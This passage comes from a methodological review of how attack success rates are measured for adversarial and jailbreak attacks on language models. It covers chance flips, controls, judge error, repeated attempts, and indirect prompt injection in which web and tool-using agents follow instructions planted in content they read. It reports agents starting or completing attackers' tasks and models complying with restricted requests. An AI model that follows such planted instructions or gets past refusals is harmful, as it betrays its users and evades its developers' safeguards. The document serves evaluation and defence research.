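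The size of the remaining variation depends on what counts as a change. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a 1,540-question memory test six times at temperature zero, and the best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. Many more individual answers may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to find the faulty lines in computer programs, with 13 runs at temperature zero. Between 42% and 87% of programs got at least two different answers, depending on the model and the set of programs. This measure is much stricter than correctness, because adding a single line to the set a model reports counts as a different answer.

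Some models can't be run at a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 accepts the setting but ignores it. Two runs on the same question gave the same final answer with different working.

Researchers can limit randomness most easily when they run the model themselves and ask for very short answers. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) did both in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They set the temperature to zero, allowed only one token for the answer, and looked for edits that would make one model fail on questions it had initially got right without affecting the other models. They report the change in accuracy, which any remaining random changes in answers would not inflate on average.

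Testing a model at a deterministic setting can hide errors. If people use the model at a higher temperature, it may often get a question wrong even though its most likely answer is right.

### Changes among answers that were already wrong

Most ASR studies don't report what happens to initially wrong answers, but *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) does. Obadinma and Zhu edited questions to lower the confidence that a model states along with its answer, and recorded how often the answer changed. The table gives averages over several datasets and ways of asking for the answer. "Mixed word edits" are random synonym swaps, word removals and changes of word order.

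| Model and attack | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, synonyms | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, mixed word edits | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, mixed word edits | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o, mixed word edits | 13.3% | 32.5% |

Under the synonym attack, wrong answers changed more often than right ones in 19 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and method. The largest exception was Llama-3-8B on one dataset, where 68.8% of right answers changed and 29.8% of wrong ones did.

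Wrong answers can change at a higher rate than right ones even without an attack. In the worked example, as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but this is 15% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones because there are fewer wrong answers. Wrong answers also tend to have lower model confidence, which makes them easier to change.

Many of the wrong answers that changed may still be wrong, but on StrategyQA's yes/no questions they should have become right. For Llama-3-8B, asked only for an answer and a confidence score, the published percentages fit 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones before the attack. The synonym attack changed 33 of each. If every changed answer switched to the other option, accuracy stayed at 65% even though the ASR was 25.4%.

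Equal numbers of flips and recoveries don't prove that the edits had no effect, even though an ineffective attack would produce the same result. In this test the model always gave its most likely answer, so the edits probably caused most of the changes. The attack targeted the model's confidence, so it could change wrong answers as well as right ones.

Another of the methods adds randomness on purpose by having the model reason step by step several times and taking the most common answer. The synonym attack changed an average of 57% of Llama-3-8B's right answers with this method, compared with 16% with a single deterministic chain of reasoning. Some of that difference may come from variation between runs, and only a rerun on the clean inputs could show how much.

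The set of initially correct answers seems to have varied too. For this random method on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the published percentages are consistent with 32, 28 and 26 correct answers before three different attacks, although the model was the same and the 200 questions apparently were too. The three ASRs therefore have different denominators.

### Requiring several correct answers

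One remedy is to ask each question several times before the attack and keep only those the model gets right every time. If a question must pass $k$ clean runs, the do-nothing ASR is

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean}(p^{k+1})}{\text{mean}(p^k)}$$

These are the results for the worked example:

| Clean runs, all correct | Questions kept | Do-nothing ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 10.6% |
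| 3 | 60.8% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 53.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 50.3% | 0.2% |

Ten runs almost eliminate chance flips, but they also eliminate almost all the uncertain questions, which may be the easiest for an attacker to flip. The ASR then covers only the model's most secure answers. Shared image sets in transfer studies have a similar problem.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) gives an idea of how many runs are enough, although it measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it answers correctly. It compared the result of one run with the overall result of five. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three runs instead of one at temperature 1.0 raised agreement to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate how reliable one or three runs are, because those runs are among the five they are compared with.

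### Subtracting a control

Another remedy is to keep the uncertain questions and measure how often answers flip by chance. After the first clean run, researchers ask the initially correct questions twice more, once with the attack and once without. The error rate without the attack is the control, and subtracting it from the ASR gives the part due to the attack.

Suppose that, in the worked example, an attack lowers the chance of a correct answer on the uncertain questions from 60% to 30% and does not affect the others. Of the 300 uncertain questions that pass the first run, the model misses 210 with the attack and 120 without it. The measured ASR is 210/800, or 26.3%. The control rate is 15%, so the attack accounts for the remaining 11.3 points.

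This is less than the relative accuracy drop of 150/800, or 18.8%. The attack harms all 500 uncertain questions equally, but the attack success rate excludes the 200 that the model answered incorrectly in the first run. Subtracting the control removes the chance flips but doesn't correct for this exclusion.

Researchers who already have several clean runs can calculate the control rate without running the model again. If each question had $n$ clean runs and the model got question $i$ right $k_i$ times, the do-nothing ASR is

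$$\frac{\sum k_i(n-k_i)}{(n-1)\sum k_i}$$

Two clean runs per question are enough to use this formula, though more give a steadier estimate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts succeeds changes what the rate measures, so the control must have the same number of attempts as the attack.

### Harmless edits as controls

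Rerunning the original question doesn't show whether any other edit would have had the same effect as the attack. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered inputs at temperature zero. For GPT-4o-mini, the number of different outputs was 24% of the number of runs when the input was repeated exactly and 57% when it was altered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. The study counted any difference in wording, so its figures can't be subtracted from an attack success rate, but a test that scores whether answers are correct could use the same design.

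Obadinma and Zhu used a control of this kind for attacks that add a string of words to the model's instructions. They compared strings optimised to lower the model's confidence against words chosen at random from a list related to confidence. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

| Added text | Llama-3-8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 45.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimised words | 55.9% | 6.9% |
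| Optimised natural sentences | 7.2% | 6.5% |

Most of the flips from the optimised words would probably have happened with random words too. Optimisation added about 11 points on Llama-3-8B and 1 point on GPT-3.5. Random words are still a danger to Llama-3-8B, since an attacker could add them without any optimisation. Comparing the optimised words with random ones shows how much the optimisation helped, but only a rerun with no added text would show how many answers change by chance.

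The last row shows why a control should resemble the attack. On Llama-3-8B, the natural sentences changed far fewer answers than the random words did, so subtracting the random-word rate would give a negative success rate. A harmless sentence of similar length would be a fairer comparison, both here and for the attack in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which adds short, irrelevant text to maths problems to make reasoning models answer wrongly.

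### Comparing probabilities question by question

With enough runs, researchers can estimate the probability of a right answer to each question without the attack, $p_i$, and with it, $q_i$, and report the difference $p_i - q_i$. They then don't have to classify questions as initially right or wrong. The average difference over all questions is the expected accuracy drop. The individual differences also show whether an attack makes right answers less likely on some questions and more likely on others, which the average hides.

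Estimating the difference for each question takes many runs. With ten runs on each side, the estimated difference for a question with $p$ = 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 22 points. An attack with no effect would still appear to lower the probability for about 41% of such questions. Counting every apparent fall as a success would bring back the original problem, so each question needs more runs or a statistical test.

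Some systems report a probability for each option, which gives more information per run. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested attacks on one such system, Jev, and called it five times without an attack for each case. The attack succeeded in all 13 cases where the attacker's choice was already ahead or close behind, but in only 5 of the other 497. In one of the 13, Jev had picked the attacker's choice in all five calls without an attack, so this success can't be attributed to the attack.

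*JevBreak* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it changes an initially correct decision to the attacker's chosen answer. Requiring a specific wrong answer reduces chance successes. If the questions in the worked example had four options and the model's errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the do-nothing ASR would fall from 15% to 5%. In *JevBreak*, adding one fixed sentence succeeded on 6.3% to 33.1% of initially correct decisions, depending on the system. Six of the seven systems were at least 90% accurate without an attack, but one was only 65% accurate, and the paper warns that this system's ASR should be read alongside its accuracy.

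## Jailbreak and agent hijacking tests: success without an attack and failure for lack of skill

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. Researchers test for jailbreaks by applying an attack to a list of harmful requests and counting how many the model complies with. The four counts from the first section also apply to these tests if refusal is treated as the correct answer. A flip is a request that the model refuses before the attack and complies with after it. A request that the model complies with even before the attack corresponds to an initially misclassified sample.

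The baseline success rate corresponds to a classifier's ordinary error rate. It is the share of requests that the model complies with when there is no attack. Jailbreak studies usually don't exclude these requests, so their "attack success rate" (ASR) is the share of all requests that the model complies with under attack, which corresponds to a classifier's error rate under attack.

### Requests that need no attack

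In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often can't show which model is safer or which attack is stronger. One of their examples is an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. It used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' usage policies restrict. With no attack, the share of requests the models complied with ranged from 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) to 52% (Vicuna 7B). For some kinds of content, including adult material, these rates reached 80% to 94%.

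Either these models were very unsafe or the requests were a poor test. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Several of the ten were questions about whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, and didn't include enough detail for it to do so.

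The original evaluation reported ASRs above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Its published examples came from another model, Llama 3, which answered nine of the ten requests in some form and refused only the clear violation. Counting those nine answers as failures gives a 90% failure rate, but Llama 3 seems to have shown good judgement.

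### What excluding these requests fixes and hides

Suppose a model complies with 50 of the 160 requests before an attack, about the same share as Llama 2, and with the same 50 plus 66 more after it.

| Measure | This attack | Attack that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with all requests | 116/160 = 72.5% | 50/160 = 31.3% |
| Flips among requests refused at first | 66/110 = 60% | 0% |

Excluding the 50 requests removes the successes that the attack did not cause, apart from those due to random variation between runs. But the second figure is the same whether the 50 were harmless or dangerous. The model did nothing wrong by answering harmless requests, but if they were dangerous, the exclusion hides its worst failures, because it answered them without an attack. A model that answers 150 of 160 dangerous requests without an attack and refuses the other ten even under attack would have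 an ASR of zero with the 150 excluded.

The exclusion also leaves in harmless requests that the model refuses out of excessive caution. If 30 of the 110 refused requests are harmless and the attack got answers to 25 of them, it got harmful answers to 41 of the 80 dangerous requests, or 51%.

Excluding requests that succeed without an attack again gives the models different denominators. At the published baseline rates, about 110 requests would remain for Llama 2 and 77 for Vicuna. Vicuna's 77 are probably the more blatant ones, since it complied with more requests without an attack.

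It is better to check the content of the requests before testing any model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend using only requests for which compliance would meet a stated definition of undesirable behaviour. If a model often complies with these requests without an attack, that is a finding about the model, and the study can report this baseline rate next to the ASR. The test also needs some ordinary requests, to detect a model that refuses everything.

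Comparisons of ASR between kinds of content can also mislead, because a higher ASR for political requests than for requests about crime may only mean that the political requests were milder.

### The drop from baseline safety

The benchmarking organisation MLCommons reports a counterpart of accuracy drop. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define a model's "Resilience Gap" as

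$$\text{safe rate with no attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

where the safe rate is the share of responses that don't violate the benchmark's rules. In the notation of the four counts, this is $(b-c)/N$. The baseline for text models uses 1,200 requests in twelve risk categories, according to MLCommons.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also take images. Of the text models, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack. The results come from a draft version of the benchmark, which covers only models with downloadable weights and doesn't name them.

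Like accuracy drop, the gap between a model's safety with and without the attack can be smaller for a model that is less safe in both conditions. MLCommons also publishes grades for both conditions, which would show when a model is less safe in both.

### One attempt or many

If a model complies with a request with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in $k$ attempts is

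$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that compared a method called Generation Exploitation with an older attack, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and one model picked the most promising response for another to judge. GCG got a single response per request. The 89% is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 31% is the rate for a single attempt.

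Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per setting. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, below GCG's 31%. GCG may well have been stronger per attempt, although the figures come from separate experiments. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the candidate attacks it generates as it runs.

The one-attempt average isn't enough to calculate the any-of-$k$ rate for a list of requests. Suppose the average is 20%. If the model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, the any-of-49 rate is also 20%. If it has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, the rate is almost 100%. In the repeated experiment, higher temperatures left the average mostly unchanged but raised the any-of-49 rate, because fewer requests had a success chance of practically zero.

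Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack when a study needs only one successful attempt to count the request as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. The 83% is also a poor estimate of how dangerous the model is, because many of the requests were harmless and the temperature was 2.0, far above normal. It is better evidence that a new attack should have to beat the same number of plain repeats.

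Repeating a request can't lower an attacker's any-of-$k$ rate, but an attack spread over several turns of conversation can succeed less often than a single-turn one. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports single-turn ASRs of 2% to 65% for 15 models and multi-turn ASRs of 8% to 88%. Gemini 3 Pro's multi-turn rate was more than 54 points higher than its single-turn rate, while the rates for all three Amazon Nova models were lower in the multi-turn test. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why some models resisted the longer attack better.

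Evaluators can also report how much a successful attack costs the attacker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI estimates that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested. It found no such attack on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000. Like the minimum perturbation size for images, cost shows a difference between models that success rates would hide if an attacker with enough money could break them all.

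### Errors by the judge

Somebody or something has to decide whether each response counts as a success. This judge is often another language model. If it recognises a share TPR of the real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures (its false positive rate), the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes, and the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates in the table follow from those figures.

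| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Failures counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Changing the judge can reverse how two models rank by ASR. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge that followed fixed rules gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judging the same attack gave 64% and 36% for the same models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

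The judge's mistakes also affect baseline success rates. A model that never complies still has a measured baseline equal to the judge's FPR. MLCommons uses the same judge with and without the attack, so if the judge's error rates stay the same, the false positives partly cancel in the Resilience Gap. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. At the error rates of either system in the table, a true drop of 20 points would be measured as 12. If the attack makes responses harder to judge, the errors no longer cancel in this way.

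False positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successful attacks, independently each time, a model that refuses a request 392 times still has a 98% chance of at least one refusal being counted as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against 6,642 human labels. The study ran five attacks on four models with 100 harmful requests, and people rated how far each response complied. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four commonly used judges averaged below 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Adjusting the judges' thresholds did not fix this, and on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong answer.

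The title overstates the evidence. People labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded plain refusals that are easy to recognise. The judges are probably much more accurate across all responses. But the flagged responses are the ones counted in a published ASR, so mistakes among them matter a great deal.

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the flagged responses were harmful. It lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also reports that ratings became rarer at each step up its five-point scale, so the two lowest levels, which are the harmless ones, must contain at least 40% of the responses. If the counts are correct, only about 22% of the responses the first judge flagged were harmful.

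The study corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

This correction removes false positives but can't restore the successes that the judge missed. Applied to systems A and B, it gives 38% and 45%, so they still look different and both figures are below the true 50%. Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true rate exactly, at least on average:

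$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

That requires people to label some of the responses that the judge called harmless, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not do.

### Agents that can't carry out the attack

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, hoping it will follow them instead of its user's. An agent would rarely carry out the attacker's goal by chance, so the success rate without an attack is usually close to zero. However, an agent may follow the planted instructions but lack the skill to finish the job, and the resulting low ASR makes it look secure.

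In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases and found that some often produced invalid outputs, for example by breaking the required format. They report one success rate for valid outputs only and another for all outputs.

| Agent | Valid outputs | ASR, valid outputs | ASR, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 24.1% | 87.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 45.1% | 86.9% | 39.2% |
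| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |

Qwen-7B looks nearly four times as vulnerable as GPT-4 by the rate for valid outputs, but slightly less vulnerable by the rate for all outputs. Zhan and colleagues prefer the rate for valid outputs because an invalid output gives little evidence of whether the agent would resist the attack. The rate for all outputs is more relevant to a user of that agent, since the attacker gets no money when the output is garbled.

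Excluding invalid outputs removes cases after the attack, as in Wheeler and colleagues' malware study, and the attack can affect which cases remain. On 51 similar cases with harmless content, Qwen-7B's outputs were valid 82% of the time and Llama 2 13B's were always valid. Under attack, Llama 2 13B produced only about 18 valid outputs in 1,054, too few to learn much about the model. If Qwen-7B had always kept to the format, its ASR could have been anywhere from 21% to 97%.

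### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures partial and complete success separately. The researchers placed hostile instructions on copies of a software development site and a discussion forum, then recorded how often web agents started to follow the instructions and how often the agents achieved the attacker's goal. The last column divides the second rate by the first.

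| Model behind the agent | Started | Completed | Completed, of those started |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems nearly as safe as GPT-4o if only completed attacks are counted, but it started on the attacker's task more than twice as often. The published version of *WASP* uses the phrase "security by incompetence" for protection that comes from an agent's lack of skill.

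These models are now old, and the attacks were simple. *ceLLMate* (2025) attributes WASP's low completion rates partly to its fixed attacks. In *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated attacker completed 86.7% of its attempts, compared with 20% for WASP's template on the same goals. So the difference between starting and finishing is not necessarily a fixed property of the agents.

Some attacks fail even earlier. One of WASP's ordinary tasks is to post a set comment on a page, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the text that contains the hostile instructions. The ASR is therefore a product of three probabilities:

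$$P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{follows, if it reads}) \times P(\text{completes, if it follows})$$

Suppose an agent always reads an attacker's instructions, follows them half the time and completes 7% of the tasks it starts. Its ASR is 3.5%. A newer version follows the instructions only a quarter of the time but completes 80% of the tasks it starts, so its ASR is 20%. The newer version is more dangerous to use, even though it resists hostile instructions better. Researchers could estimate the completion rate separately by giving the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests from its user, although an agent that refuses harmful requests would then look less skilled than it is.

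Caution can also look like a lack of skill. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default instructions, but the records showed that it often held back from financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. This makes sense for testing whether the model can tell an attacker's instructions from its user's, but it removes what could be a safeguard in ordinary use. Zhan and colleagues avoided the issue by adding the missing details to the attackers' instructions, about 30% of which had been incomplete.

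*Render Before Reading* also counts success in two ways. The strict rule requires the agent to achieve the attacker's exact goal, while the relaxed rule also accepts attempts with wrong or incomplete details. The relaxed rate depends less on the agent's skill, so it is more like WASP's rate for starting the task.

### Security at the cost of usefulness

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, report how well the agent does its real job alongside the ASR. Their benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as managing email or paying bills, and 629 combinations of a user task with an attacker's goal. It gives three figures:

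- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted ASR:** the share of attacked cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

Benign utility corresponds to clean accuracy, and utility under attack to accuracy under attack. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection worked. One goal required two unrelated actions, and GPT-4o often completed one of them but never both.

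Researchers sometimes call the complement of utility under attack the "untargeted" ASR. It counts every task the agent would have failed anyway as a success for the attacker. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B completed 24.9% of user tasks under attack and 4.2% of the attackers' goals (the targeted ASR). Its untargeted ASR would be 75.1%, so the same test could make the model look very fragile or very secure, depending on which rate is reported. Further training raised its completion rate for user tasks to 31.8% and lowered the targeted ASR to 0.9%, so a more useful agent isn't always easier to hijack.

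Defences can also lower the ASR by stopping the agent from doing its work. The table gives results from *CT0* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026), which used AgentDojo tasks to test programs that screen what an agent reads or does.

| Study and defence | Targeted ASR | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| *CT0*, no guard | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| *CT0*, first guard | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
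| *CT0*, second guard | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |
| *AutoDojo*, no guard | under 10% | 89.5% |
| *AutoDojo*, PIGuard | 0% | 54.4% |

The two guards in *CT0* have similar ASRs, and the difference between 4 and 2 successes could easily be due to chance. The real difference is in the user tasks, where the agent loses ten of its 23 successes with the first guard and only one with the second. A third guard, which looks for fixed patterns of text, blocked every attack but cut user tasks completed under attack from 42 of 64 to 18.

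The *AutoDojo* results are for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that resists the standard attack fairly well even without a guard. PIGuard cut that attack's success rate to 0% but also stopped the agent from completing more than a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. *AutoDojo*'s own adaptive attack still got past PIGuard in 8.2% of cases, more often than the standard attack succeeded with no guard.
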